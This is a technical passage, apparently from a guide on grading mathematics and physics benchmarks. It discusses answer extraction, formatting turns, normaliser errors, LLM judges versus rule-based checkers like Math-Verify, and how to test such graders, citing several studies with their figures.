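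A single call can also extract the answer and judge it, as with the judge prompts of the *Physics* benchmark and of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions. The evaluator then doesn't have to write comparison rules. But the model has access to the reference answer during extraction, which can influence what it extracts. If a response gives both 12 and 15 without choosing between them, and the reference is 15, the model may extract 15 and then accept it. The stored extraction would not show that the response was ambiguous.

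Jo and colleagues tried smaller models instead of the tested model for the second turn and got similar scores. They still recommend the tested model because they see stating the final answer as part of what the benchmark measures. That is reasonable for a test of a complete system, but if the score is meant to measure only mathematics, a separate extractor that sees neither the problem nor the reference answer is better.

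### CritPt's formatting turn

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) splits each attempt into two turns. In the first turn, the model solves the problem step by step in ordinary text and LaTeX, and ends with a line that starts "Final Answer:". The answer should be an exact value if possible and otherwise have at least 12 significant digits, unless the problem specifies a precision.

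In the second turn, the model receives a Python template and must put its final answer into it. The researchers tell it that this step is "purely for formatting/display purposes" and that it must not reason further or import other packages. In their published example, the task is to find the fidelity of an encoded quantum state as a function of a gate error rate $p$. The template contains a function, `answer(p)`, a description of its input and output, and one line to complete, `F_logical = ...`. The model replaces the dots with a SymPy expression, and CritPt's grading code checks the completed function.

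Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the split. Converting to SymPy too early could distort the intermediate steps of a solution, and a common template reduces parsing errors caused by differences in models' output styles.

There is good evidence that asking for a strict format during the solution can do harm, at least for some models. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free answers with answers in structured formats such as JSON. These are the results for JSON on MATH-500:

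| Model | Free answer (%) | JSON requested (points) | JSON requested and enforced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.3 | +2.1 | +4.7 |

"Enforced" means the software blocked any token that would break the format. Across Lee and colleagues' tasks, letting the open models answer freely and then reformat in a second turn recovered most of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues graded MATH-500 with an LLM judge because SymPy-based extraction missed correct answers in some formats and so exaggerated the loss. The losses are therefore probably not a grading artefact.

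*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) found that enforcing a structure with the Outlines library guaranteed the format on GSM8K but lowered accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) recommends a separate formatting step for weaker models on hard tasks and finds that format makes little difference to strong models. CritPt's separate formatting step was a sensible precaution because the benchmark was very hard for every model in 2025, but it probably does little to improve the solutions of the strongest current models.

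The second turn can introduce conversion errors. The reference answer to the quantum example is one polynomial divided by another, with nine fractional coefficients such as 253952/50625. Miscopying one digit would make a correct solution count as wrong. In the original results, the best model without tools, GPT-5, averaged 5.7% over five runs of 70 problems, which is 20 correct answers out of 350. Each such error on a correct solution would have lowered its score by a twentieth.

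The model can also change its answer while copying it. The whole derivation is in its context, so it may correct a mistake even when instructed not to reason. The template is provided too late to affect the first solution, but it could still prompt a correction because it shows which variables the answer depends on and what type of object to return.

The grader reads only the code from the second turn, so it does not detect when the first turn ended with no final answer or with two. A template that the model leaves blank still runs, because its three-dot placeholder is a valid value in Python. An evaluator can measure the second turn's effect by storing both turns and counting how often the "Final Answer:" line and the code disagree.

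EnvCommons' *CritPt*, a third-party version of the benchmark, has no formatting turn. The model submits the code directly, and the same server grades it. In one variant, the model first tries out calculations in a sandbox. The model can't revise its answer between turns, but if it makes a conversion error, there is no written answer to compare with the code. Scores from the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

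### How a normaliser changes a score

Here are some ways a normaliser can fail, several of them with the trolley problem, whose reference answer is 3.0 m:

| What the normaliser does | Response | Normalised answer | Reference | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes an unfinished answer | stops at $d=v^2/(2a)$ with $v=3$, $a=1.5$ | 3 m | 3.0 m | raises |
| Repairs a wrong answer | "12 × 12 = 124" | 144 | 144 | raises |
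| Picks the right candidate | "$x=2$ or $x=-3$" | 2 | 2 | raises |
| Picks an abandoned candidate | "12. No, it must be 15." | 12 | 15 | lowers |
| Rounds to a neater value | 2.96 m | 3 m | 3.0 m | raises, at 1% tolerance |
| Rounds off needed digits | 2.449490 | 2.45 | $\sqrt6$ | lowers, at $10^{-6}$ tolerance |
| Drops a unit before a numerical comparison | 300 cm | 300 | 3.0 m | lowers |
| Drops a unit before a numerical comparison | 3.0 cm | 3.0 | 3.0 m | raises |
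| Drops a condition | $x>0$, $x\neq1$ | $x>0$ | $x>0$, $x\neq1$ | lowers |
| Follows the reference | "between 2 and 4 m" | 3 m | 3.0 m | raises |

Each entry marked "raises" in the table is a false positive, and each marked "lowers" is a false negative. Dropping a condition can raise or lower the score, because the same omission would raise it if the reference were $x>0$.

A normaliser needs some mathematical ability to complete an answer, repair it or choose the right candidate, whereas most of the changes that lower scores come from carelessness. A more capable normaliser will therefore probably make fewer errors that lower scores but may make more that raise them. These repairs also favour some tested models over others, because a model that often runs out of tokens gives the normaliser more to complete than one that always finishes.

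Some repairs are hard to classify. Few people would object to adding a missing closing bracket if the formula has only one sensible reading. But if the bracket could go in two places and only one of them gives the reference answer, where the normaliser puts it determines whether the response is marked correct.

### How reliable model-based extraction is

The most careful study of extraction errors uses multiple choice, where the extractor only has to return a letter. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, put 50 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, to five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters under four prompts. Four people read the resulting 1,000 responses without seeing the reference answers. They recorded the letter that each response chose, or marked it as having no valid answer. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects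 for chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Prompt | Text patterns | xFinder, 8 billion parameters | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a fixed format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| No format instruction | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning, then a fixed format | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

A language model does almost no better than text patterns when the response is little more than a letter in a fixed format. It is more useful on free text, but it also makes more mistakes there. On maths and science benchmarks, models now usually reason before answering, and xFinder performs worst relative to people on responses of this kind.

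Its main mistake was returning a letter where people had found no valid answer. This happened with 58 responses, half of them from the reasoning prompt, and ten of those had hit the 512-token limit.

Molfese and colleagues then built larger tests from the same benchmark. In one, they had a language model change the stated answer so that it contradicted the working, and in another, each response argued for more than one option. The better of two xFinder models flagged only 1.3% of the contradictory responses and 3.3% of those with several answers. Missing a contradiction matters less for final-answer grading, because if the change made a correct answer wrong, an extractor that returns the stated letter still correctly marks the response wrong. Missing competing answers is more serious because the mark can depend on which answer the extractor picks.

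Their last test gave the most worrying result. The response listed every option with a note that one was correct, but not which one, so the extractor should always have reported no valid answer. On MMLU-Redux, the 8-billion-parameter xFinder returned a letter 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, against 25% for guessing. About 40% of responses that contained no answer would therefore have counted as correct. The same calculation gives 56% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The smaller xFinder, with half a billion parameters, also returned many letters, but on MMLU-Redux they were correct only slightly more often than guesses would be. This is consistent with more capable extractors repairing more answers.

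The researchers wrote these responses to provoke the error, so the rate on ordinary unfinished responses may be much lower. Open-answer maths questions also give an extractor no list of options to choose from, but a long unfinished solution gives it far more help than such a list would.

#### Mathematics answers

Yu and colleagues tested extraction on mathematics as well, with models from 2024 or earlier. Their test responses came from benchmarks that they had not used in training, and people labelled the correct extraction. "Verdict correct" in this table means that the method reached the right decision about whether the response was correct:

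| Method, on mathematics | Answer extracted correctly (%) | Verdict correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LM Eval Harness, text patterns | 20.9 | 58.1 |
| OpenCompass, text patterns | 68.1 | 91.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 92.3 | 99.7 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5 | 99.7 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 extracted only 67.0% of these answers correctly. When it was given the reference answer and judged responses directly, 93.1% of its verdicts were correct, or 96.1% if it reasoned first. A small model trained for extraction beat a much larger general one at both tasks. Current general models would presumably do much better than GPT-4.

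Verdicts are more accurate than extractions because many extraction errors don't change the verdict. If the tested model's answer was wrong, a badly extracted version of it will usually be wrong too. The larger xFinder extracted 4.5% of the mathematics answers incorrectly, but only 0.3% of its verdicts were wrong. As tested models improve, more of their answers are correct, so more extraction errors cause correct answers to be marked wrong. An extractor that looked nearly perfect on weak models may therefore need testing again on stronger ones.

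#### What a second turn adds

For each of five models, Jo and colleagues compared regenerated answers with those extracted by the best of several rules. On MMLU, regeneration raised scores by between 1.2 and 5.0 points. On GSM8K, it raised the score of the distilled DeepSeek R1 model based on Llama from 69.2% to 76.0%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.8 points. To check whether the gains were real, people labelled 300 MMLU responses on which the two methods disagreed. The regenerated answer matched the human labels far more often than the extracted one. Jo and colleagues also note that a regenerated answer sometimes differs from the one the response explicitly gave.

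Some of the gain could come from completing unfinished responses, which Jo and colleagues count as an advantage of the method. Their figures set an upper limit on this for MMLU. For Qwen3-32B, 2.8% of responses were unfinished, and the best rule already scored 37.1% of those as correct. Completing the rest could add at most 1.8 of the 5.0 points the model gained. For the R1 model based on Qwen3-8B, 6.8% were unfinished and the limit is 5.1 points. This is more than the 3.1 points it gained, so completing unfinished responses could account for all of its improvement.

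Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a way to separate such effects. They studied self-correction, in which a model reviews its first answer and may revise it, but the arithmetic works for any second turn:

$$\Delta = C + R - L$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in score, and $C$ is the net change among responses whose answers were readable both before and after. $R$ is the share of all responses that went from unreadable to correct, and $L$ is the share that went from correct to unreadable. Suppose a model scores 60 on 100 problems, and a second turn makes nine unreadable answers readable and correct, makes two correct answers unreadable and changes one correct answer to a wrong one. Then $\Delta = -1+9-2 = 6$, so the score rises to 66 even though the answers that were readable both times got slightly worse.

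Chen and colleagues applied this to 29 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations where a meaningful share of first answers was unreadable, changes in readability generally affected the score more than changes of answer. In five further combinations, which used two much larger models, the score rose by as much as 27.5 points, but $C$ was exactly zero in all five.

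$R$ does not prove that the first response already contained the right answer, since the model may have worked it out in the second turn. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the written reasoning in both the first and the revised response fixed and made the model state an answer from each, allowing only option letters or the characters of a number. This removed a median of 71% of the gap between $\Delta$ and $C$. Most of the apparent improvement was thus due to format, though forcing an answer also gives the model a small new chance to solve the problem.

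### Testing a normaliser

The most effective precaution is to give the normaliser less information. It cannot be biased towards a reference answer it hasn't seen, and it is less able to solve the problem itself if it hasn't seen the question. In the test with no stated answer, an extractor that had not seen the question could have done little but guess from the wording of the options. Some answers need context, such as "the second one" or a bare number whose unit is in the question. The evaluator can supply the required unit and type of answer without the whole problem. The normaliser may still repair some answers, because long working usually restates most of the problem.

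The evaluator can also require a verbatim span, so the extractor must copy its answer from the response character for character. A program can then search the response for the span and reject it if it does not appear. This check would reject "3 m" for the unfinished trolley solution, because "3 m" is nowhere in it. Fixed rules can convert units and notation afterwards. If an answer has several parts in different places, the extractor should return several spans. If a response mentions both 12 and 15, either would pass, so the check cannot detect that the extractor chose the wrong one.

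If the normaliser has to rewrite answers, as CritPt's second turn does, the evaluator should store each answer before and after the rewrite. Computer algebra can compare many of the pairs automatically, and a person can read those that differ in value or that the software cannot parse. The evaluator should also sort the differences by whether they raised or lowered the score. If nearly all raised it, the normaliser is probably correcting errors in the answers.

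Running the normaliser again on the same stored responses shows how stable its output is. Responses that it normalises differently on different runs are often ambiguous, and a person should look at them first. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a response was normalised correctly, because the model may repair a mistake in the response the same way every time. Comparing the results with those of a normaliser from another developer is more likely to reveal such repairs.

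The most direct test is to give the normaliser responses that should not score. An evaluator can make these from correct responses by cutting off the ending, replacing the final answer with a wrong one, or adding a second answer that contradicts it. The normaliser should report no answer for the cut responses, return the wrong answer unchanged for the altered ones, and apply the benchmark's rule to the contradictory ones. If a cut or altered response scores as correct, the normaliser has repaired it. If 5% of a model's responses are unfinished and the normaliser turns 40% of them into correct answers, the published score is two percentage points too high.

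A normaliser that always reported no answer would do well on the cut responses, so the test also needs ordinary responses with clear answers. Chen and colleagues used a similar control when they had models continue their own unfinished responses with the words "Therefore, my final answer is". They ran the same continuation on 40 responses whose answers were already readable, and trusted the method only if it reproduced at least 90% of those answers. That threshold is too lenient for a normaliser used to compute a published score, because changing one answer in ten could move the score by several points. An evaluator should expect almost no changes to clear answers and should read every one that occurs.

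## Using a language model to judge whether two answers are equivalent

An LLM judge can compare two answers without a separate rule for each notation. It can match "all real numbers except −4" with $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$, and it can use context to recognise that $0.5\pi$ and 90° are the same angle in a geometry problem. However, a judge can get the mathematics wrong, and its mistakes are harder to predict than a parser's.

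### What rules miss

The main argument for using a judge is that rules reject some correct answers. Huang and colleagues counted these in 8,000 responses to problems from four training sets for mathematical reasoning. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and on a sample of 1,000 its labels agreed closely with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The rules accepted 86% of the correct answers on average, but this varied a lot between problem sets and fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, which has harder problems. On general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of the correct answers. It also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from reasoning models (92% on average) than from weaker models.

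*Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) argues for using a language-model judge, citing similar failures in two popular evaluation frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL. How much a judge helps depends on the kind of answers a benchmark has. It would correct few grading errors on AIME, but on a science benchmark with units, formulas and short phrases, rules alone could mark half of the correct answers wrong.

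### Where Math-Verify and a judge disagree

Even good symbolic software has difficulty with some answers. The answers in PrincipiaBench, a graduate-level benchmark from Meta, are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports that SymPy failed to match $-4n\mathrm{i}$ with $-4in$, which differ only in the order of the symbols and the typeface of the i. It also failed to match two otherwise identical infinite products because one used $n$ as its index and the other $m$.

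To choose a grader, the researchers sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, 100 in each direction. Two people labelled each answer, and the 168 on which they gave the same label became a test set. The paper describes a comparison of Math-Verify with 13 language models and gives results for nine:

| Grader | Type | Correct verdicts, of 168 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
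| Math-Verify | rules | 10 | 5.95 |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion parameters | trained to verify | 137 | 81.55 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion | trained to verify | 139 | 82.74 |
| CompassVerifier, 7 billion | trained to verify | 149 | 88.69 |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | trained to verify | 154 | 91.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | general | 155 | 92.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | general | 157 | 93.45 |
| o3 | general | 158 | 94.05 |
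| GPT-OSS-20B | general | 159 | 94.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | general | 160 | 95.24 |

Math-Verify scored only 5.95% mostly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They used only answers on which Math-Verify and o3 gave opposite verdicts, so exactly one grader was right each time and the two scores must add up to 100%. The result shows that o3 is usually right when the two disagree, but not how accurate either grader is on ordinary answers, most of which they presumably agree on. The researchers also left out the 32 answers without a shared label, which probably removed some of the hardest.

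The direction of Math-Verify's errors is more surprising. Its precision and sensitivity on this test imply that it wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70. Huang and colleagues found almost no wrong acceptances, but their problems mostly had simpler answers. The 88 cases show that a rule-based grader's "correct" verdict is less trustworthy when the answer is a matrix or a set of inequalities. They don't show how common wrong acceptances are, because Aggarwal and colleagues sampled both directions equally.

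The two studies also had conflicting results on whether it helps to train a model specially for judging. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, a general model with 4 billion parameters did slightly better than a trained verifier eight times its size. In Huang and colleagues' test, on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter general-verifier had a sensitivity of 86%, while no general model of up to 7 billion parameters exceeded 59%. This is most likely because Huang and colleagues' general models were older, mostly from the Qwen2.5 generation. An evaluator choosing today would do better to start with a recent general model.

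A judge that agrees with people on most test cases can still be unreliable. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on problems with complex answers, using different graders to decide which responses earned a reward. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the model's average score over several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8. With general-verifier, which had agreed with people on 83% of the test cases, it fell to 9.5. When the training answers were mostly numerical, the choice of grader changed the result by less than two points. Some judges accept meaningless responses, so an evaluator should read a sample of the accepted answers as well as the rejected ones.

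A judge's verdicts can also contradict each other. When Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to group equivalent answers, it sometimes judged $a_1$ equal to $a_2$ and $a_2$ equal to $a_3$, but $a_1$ not equal to $a_3$. They also dropped 128 of 2,286 benchmark problems because verdicts on them varied too much.

### Rules first, then a judge

A hybrid grader, like the one in UGPhysics, sends a judge only the answers that its rules have rejected. If the rules accept a share $s_r$ of the correct answers, and the judge accepts a share $s_j$ of the correct answers that reach it, the sensitivity of the whole grader is

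$$s = s_r + (1-s_r)\,s_j .$$

The same formula, with the two false positive rates in place of $s_r$ and $s_j$, gives the share of wrong answers marked correct. Adding the judge can therefore only raise a score.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, the grader accepted 74 of the 80 correct ones and one of the wrong ones. A judge that rechecks the rejected answers would be given six correct ones and 19 wrong ones. Suppose it accepts four of the six and one of the 19. The score rises from 75 to 80, which happens to be the true value, and the number of wrong verdicts falls from seven to four.

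The answers left for the judge are harder than average because the rules have already accepted the easy matches. In Huang and colleagues' data, only about one in six of these remaining answers was correct. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. Combining the rules with the judge raised sensitivity by about three percentage points over rules alone and kept precision above 98%.

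The rules in this design save money and protect against the judge's mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that small judges working alone could have lower sensitivity than the hybrid, because they reasoned too much about simple cases and rejected answers that a parser would have matched.

A hybrid doesn't correct answers that the rules wrongly accept, so it would have passed all 88 that Math-Verify wrongly accepted in the Principia test. This hardly matters for whole numbers. For sets, matrices and inequalities, it is safer to send every answer to the judge as well and have a person review disagreements between the rules and the judge, as MathArena does.

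### Two judges on Omni-MATH

Which model acts as the judge can matter as much as whether a model or a set of rules does the judging. Ballon and colleagues studied this with Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read all the problem statements twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for comparison with a short answer, because they needed a figure, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were broken. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems.

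Two judges graded the same responses. Omni-Judge is a small open model that Omni-MATH's creators had trained for the purpose. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with a prompt adapted from Humanity's Last Exam. The last column gives the gap on the hardest quarter of the problems:

| Tested model | Judged by GPT-5 mini (%) | Judged by Omni-Judge (%) | Gap (points) | Gap on hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
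| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.93 | 83.43 | −6.5 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.87 | 86.99 | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.53 | 83.47 | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 82.95 | 77.45 | −5.5 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.29 | 74.93 | −4.4 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads by three points when GPT-5 mini is the judge, but comes third, more than three points behind Kimi K2 Thinking, when Omni-Judge is. On the easiest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge's scores were only 1.5 to 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's for every model, which would barely affect a ranking. An evaluator who compared the judges only on easy problems would therefore have missed most of the disagreement. The gap also varied by subject. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, it was 8.9 to 11.7 points on calculus problems, compared with 1.6 to 5.6 on geometry.

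The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. They found an error in the data set in 14 cases. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the 84 remaining cases with a clear result, mostly because it misjudged whether answers were equivalent. Omni-Judge had not followed its instructions in ten cases.

If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge misgraded around 270 of GPT-5's answers, or 6.5% of the total. Yet the two judges' scores for GPT-5 differ by only about one point. The totals imply that GPT-5 mini accepted roughly 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and Omni-Judge accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so Omni-Judge's false negatives and false positives nearly cancelled.

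The audit covers only one tested model and only the answers on which the judges disagreed, so it misses mistakes that both judges made. GPT-5 mini may also make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5 because they come from the same model family. The result is strong evidence against Omni-Judge but weaker evidence that GPT-5 mini is accurate.

#### An easy equivalence

One of the disagreements concerned a conical flask. Standing on its base, it holds water to a depth of 1 inch. Upside down, the water is 2 inches deep. If the cone has height $h$, the air above the water in the first position forms a cone of height $h-1$. The volumes of similar cones grow with the cube of their heights, so

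$$h^3-(h-1)^3=2^3, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad h=\frac{3+\sqrt{93}}{6}.$$

GPT-5 answered $\frac{3+\sqrt{93}}6$, which equals the reference answer, $\frac12+\frac{\sqrt{93}}6$, because $\frac12=\frac36$. Omni-Judge rejected the answer, citing a supposed mistake in handling the water depths. GPT-5 mini put both terms of the reference over six and accepted the answer. Symbolic comparison would normally show that the two are equal too, so running a rule-based check before Omni-Judge would have avoided this error.

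#### A hard equivalence

Another problem asked for the smallest possible value of $\sum_{i=1}^n\min(a_i,2i-1)$ when $a_1,\dots,a_n$ is a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to $n$. The reference answer was a sum, and GPT-5 gave a closed formula:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left\lceil\frac{n(n+1)}{3}\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For $n=4$, the sum is $1+3+2+1=7$, and the formula rounds $20/3$ up to 7.

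To prove that they always agree, note that $2i-1$ rises with $i$ while $n+1-i$ falls. The smaller term is $2i-1$ until $i$ reaches $k=\lceil (n+2)/3\rceil$, and $n+1-i$ from there on. Adding the two parts gives

$$(k-1)^2+\frac{(n-k+1)(n-k+2)}{2}.$$

If $n=3m$, then $k=m+1$ and the total is $m^2+m(2m+1)=m(3m+1)$, which equals $n(n+1)/3$. If $n=3m+2$, the total is also $n(n+1)/3$. If $n=3m+1$, the total is $3m^2+3m+1$, which exceeds $n(n+1)/3$ by $\frac{1}{3}$ and so equals $n(n+1)/3$ rounded up.

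Omni-Judge rejected the answer because the two expressions have different structures and only one contains a rounding function. GPT-5 mini found the argument for equivalence and accepted the answer. The two mathematicians confirmed the equivalence with the help of five language models. Judging this kind of problem can take as much mathematics as solving a separate exercise. A program that computed both expressions for the first 20 values of $n$ would have given strong evidence of equivalence with very little computation.

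### What the judge sees

A judge may need the problem as well as the two answers to decide whether they are equivalent. The judge in Hazy Research's *math500*, a grader for MATH-500 from a Stanford group, receives the tested model's response and the reference answer but not the problem. It therefore cannot determine that a bare "300" should be in metres, or that the problem required a factorised polynomial. Including the problem takes little extra compute, and the judges for PrincipiaBench, Omni-MATH and IMO-AnswerBench all receive it.

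Whether the judge should see the full response is less clear. A judge that sees all of it can find an answer in an unexpected place, but the reference answer can influence which part it picks out. Long working may also lead the judge to mark the argument instead of the result, and it uses up the token limit. Omni-Judge ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which had to hold the prompt's worked examples, the problem and the response. Aggarwal and colleagues extract the answer first and show the judge only the problem, the reference answer and the extracted answer. This seems better for short final answers, provided the evaluator has tested the extraction separately.

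#### Two prompts

Models tested on Humanity's Last Exam are prompted to give their reasoning and then a final answer. A judge model, o3-mini in the original evaluation, compares this answer with the reference. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the judge allows for equivalent formats such as decimals, fractions and "estimations". The judge therefore has to decide how close an estimate must be. If the reference is 3.0 m and the model answers 2.9 m, the verdict could differ between judges, or between two runs of the same judge. It is better to state a percentage tolerance in the judge's prompt, or to have a program compare the numbers.

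In the version that Ballon and colleagues adapted, the judge fills in three fields: the extracted final answer, its reasoning and whether the answer is correct. Recording the extracted answer helps to separate extraction errors from comparison errors.

The prompt for IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 Olympiad problems with short answers, is stricter. The judge must ignore the working, give no partial credit and reject a solution that has no clear final answer. The order of a set's elements does not matter unless the problem requires a particular order. Before rejecting an answer as different from the reference answer, the judge must "actively try to prove they are the same".

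That instruction pushes towards acceptance, so one might expect false positives. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, found very few. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, they compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 800 solutions:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 517 | 8 | 525 |
| Wrong according to people | 1 | 274 | 275 |

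The judge's sensitivity was 98.5% and its specificity was 99.6%. At these rates, a true score of 65.6% would be measured as 64.8%. Only two models wrote the solutions, and one of them was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, so the judge's error rate could be higher for a model that writes its answers differently.

### A verdict or a number

Most judges for final answers return one of two labels, such as "Equivalent" and "Not Equivalent". Some evaluators ask for a number instead, and the choice of scale then affects the result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer problems from several benchmarks and grade its own answers on 13 numerical scales. The responses and grading criteria stayed the same, and the researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 100:

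| Benchmark | Scale from 0 to 5 | Lowest of 13 scales | Highest of 13 scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 120 problems | 70.7 | 65.7 | 71.9 |
| MATH-500 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 89.1 |
| GPQA | 77.5 | 73.0 | 80.0 |

An AIME answer is a whole number that is either right or wrong, so the six-point spread comes entirely from the grading. The lowest AIME score came from a scale of 0.74 to 1.48, which nobody would choose in practice. But even the ordinary scale of 0 to 1 gave 67.4, over three points below the scale of 0 to 5.

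On average, changing the scale moved 11.8% of individual scores by more than ten points on tasks with checkable answers, compared with 19.9% on tasks that ask about quality. Kim and colleagues did not test a plain yes/no verdict, so their study doesn't measure how much steadier one would be. There is still little reason to score a final answer with a number, because the evaluator would have to choose a cut-off or report an average that is no longer the share of correct answers.

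A language-model judge is more useful if it can label unclear cases as well as choose between "equivalent" and "not equivalent", because the evaluator can then check the unclear ones by hand. Aggarwal and colleagues gave their human labellers an "I don't know" option but required their judge to choose one of two labels.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first. The IMO-AnswerBench prompt therefore makes the judge state the reference answer and the extracted answer, then compare them, before it gives a grade. Reasoning seems to help, as it did when Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge.

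Small models are a partial exception. xVerify, one of the better verifiers in Huang and colleagues' comparison, gives its verdict without reasoning first. At 3 billion parameters, it did better than reasoning judges more than twice its size. But it was trained specifically for this task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

A judge also needs enough tokens to reason. Omni-Judge could write at most 300, which is enough to compare two fractions but very tight for the proof about the rounded-up formula.

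### Fallbacks

Graders need a rule for when the judge sometimes returns output that the software can't read. Hazy Research's grader prompts its judge for a short explanation followed by true or false, in a structured format called JSON. If it can't read the output, it tries again, for up to three attempts in total. If all three fail, it uses a language model to extract both answers, cleans them up and tests whether the strings are identical.

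The language-model judge and the string comparison both return true or false. The grader records which one it used in the accompanying data and writes a warning to its log, but the final score doesn't show that some answers were marked by the flexible judge and others by the much stricter string comparison.

Some kinds of answer probably also cause more failures than others. The judge can write at most 500 tokens, and its output is not valid JSON if it is cut off or if it quotes a LaTeX command such as `\sqrt` without doubling the backslash. Answers that contain roots, or whose equivalence takes a long explanation, are therefore more likely to be graded by the string comparison, which handles them worst. Repeating the request may not help, because the grader's settings make the judge's output nearly the same each time.

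The effect on the score depends on how often the grader falls back to string comparison. String comparison lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 by 18 points. If the grader fell back on 5% of responses and lost answers at that rate, the score would drop by 0.9 points. If it fell back on half of them, perhaps because a provider's update to the judge had changed its output format, the score would drop by 9 points. An evaluator should count the fallbacks for each tested model and rerun the judge on those responses before publishing a score.

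Replacing a benchmark's judge with rules is a less visible switch. *Formula-One Prompting* (Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2026) includes IMO-AnswerBench among its tests but grades problems with definite answers by text patterns and a numerical tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are functions or intervals, which text patterns handle poorly. The paper's comparisons between prompting methods may still be sound, but its scores are not directly comparable with those of Luong and colleagues.

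### When the reference answer is wrong

A judge told to trust the reference answer will reject a correct answer when the reference is wrong, unless it ignores the instruction and relies on its own mathematics. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction. Ballon and colleagues found roughly 12 errors in its verdicts, nine of which came from faults in the data set. They had cleaned the problem statements but not the reference answers.

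Omni-Judge sometimes gave the right verdict in such cases for a bad reason. In the problem whose reference answer lists only four of the infinitely many integer pairs that solve it, Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's complete solution because it included those four. By the same reasoning, it would accept the wrong answer "all pairs of positive integers".

Language models show the same deference when marking physics. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five leading models mark answers to school and university questions. Official solutions brought the models' marks closer to those of human markers, and false solutions pushed them further away, so the models were relying on the supplied solution instead of checking the physics.

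Benchmarks of very hard questions are especially prone to errors, because few people can check the answers. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later paid for reports of errors and had students solve a sample of the questions. Even so, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had to drop 11 of the 90 physics questions it initially took from the benchmark. Some were ill-posed, and others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to one question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes $10^7$, but $10^6$ is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

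Letting the judge overrule the reference makes the score harder to interpret, because the judge would then be solving the problems itself, and a mistake it shares with the tested model would count as a correct answer. It is better to have the judge compare each answer with the reference and report any suspected error in a separate field. People can then check those problems, correct the references and rescore every model. Problems on which two judges disagree are also worth checking, as the 14 faulty problems in Ballon and colleagues' sample of 100 show.

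### Answer formats that suit a judge

Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether models and people ranked physics work in the same order of quality. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was above 0.6 for structured questions and above 0.83 for plots, but close to zero for essays, where marking guidance did not improve it. The marks allowed partial credit, so these figures don't carry over to right-or-wrong verdicts on final answers, but they do suggest that a judge tested on one format may not work on another.

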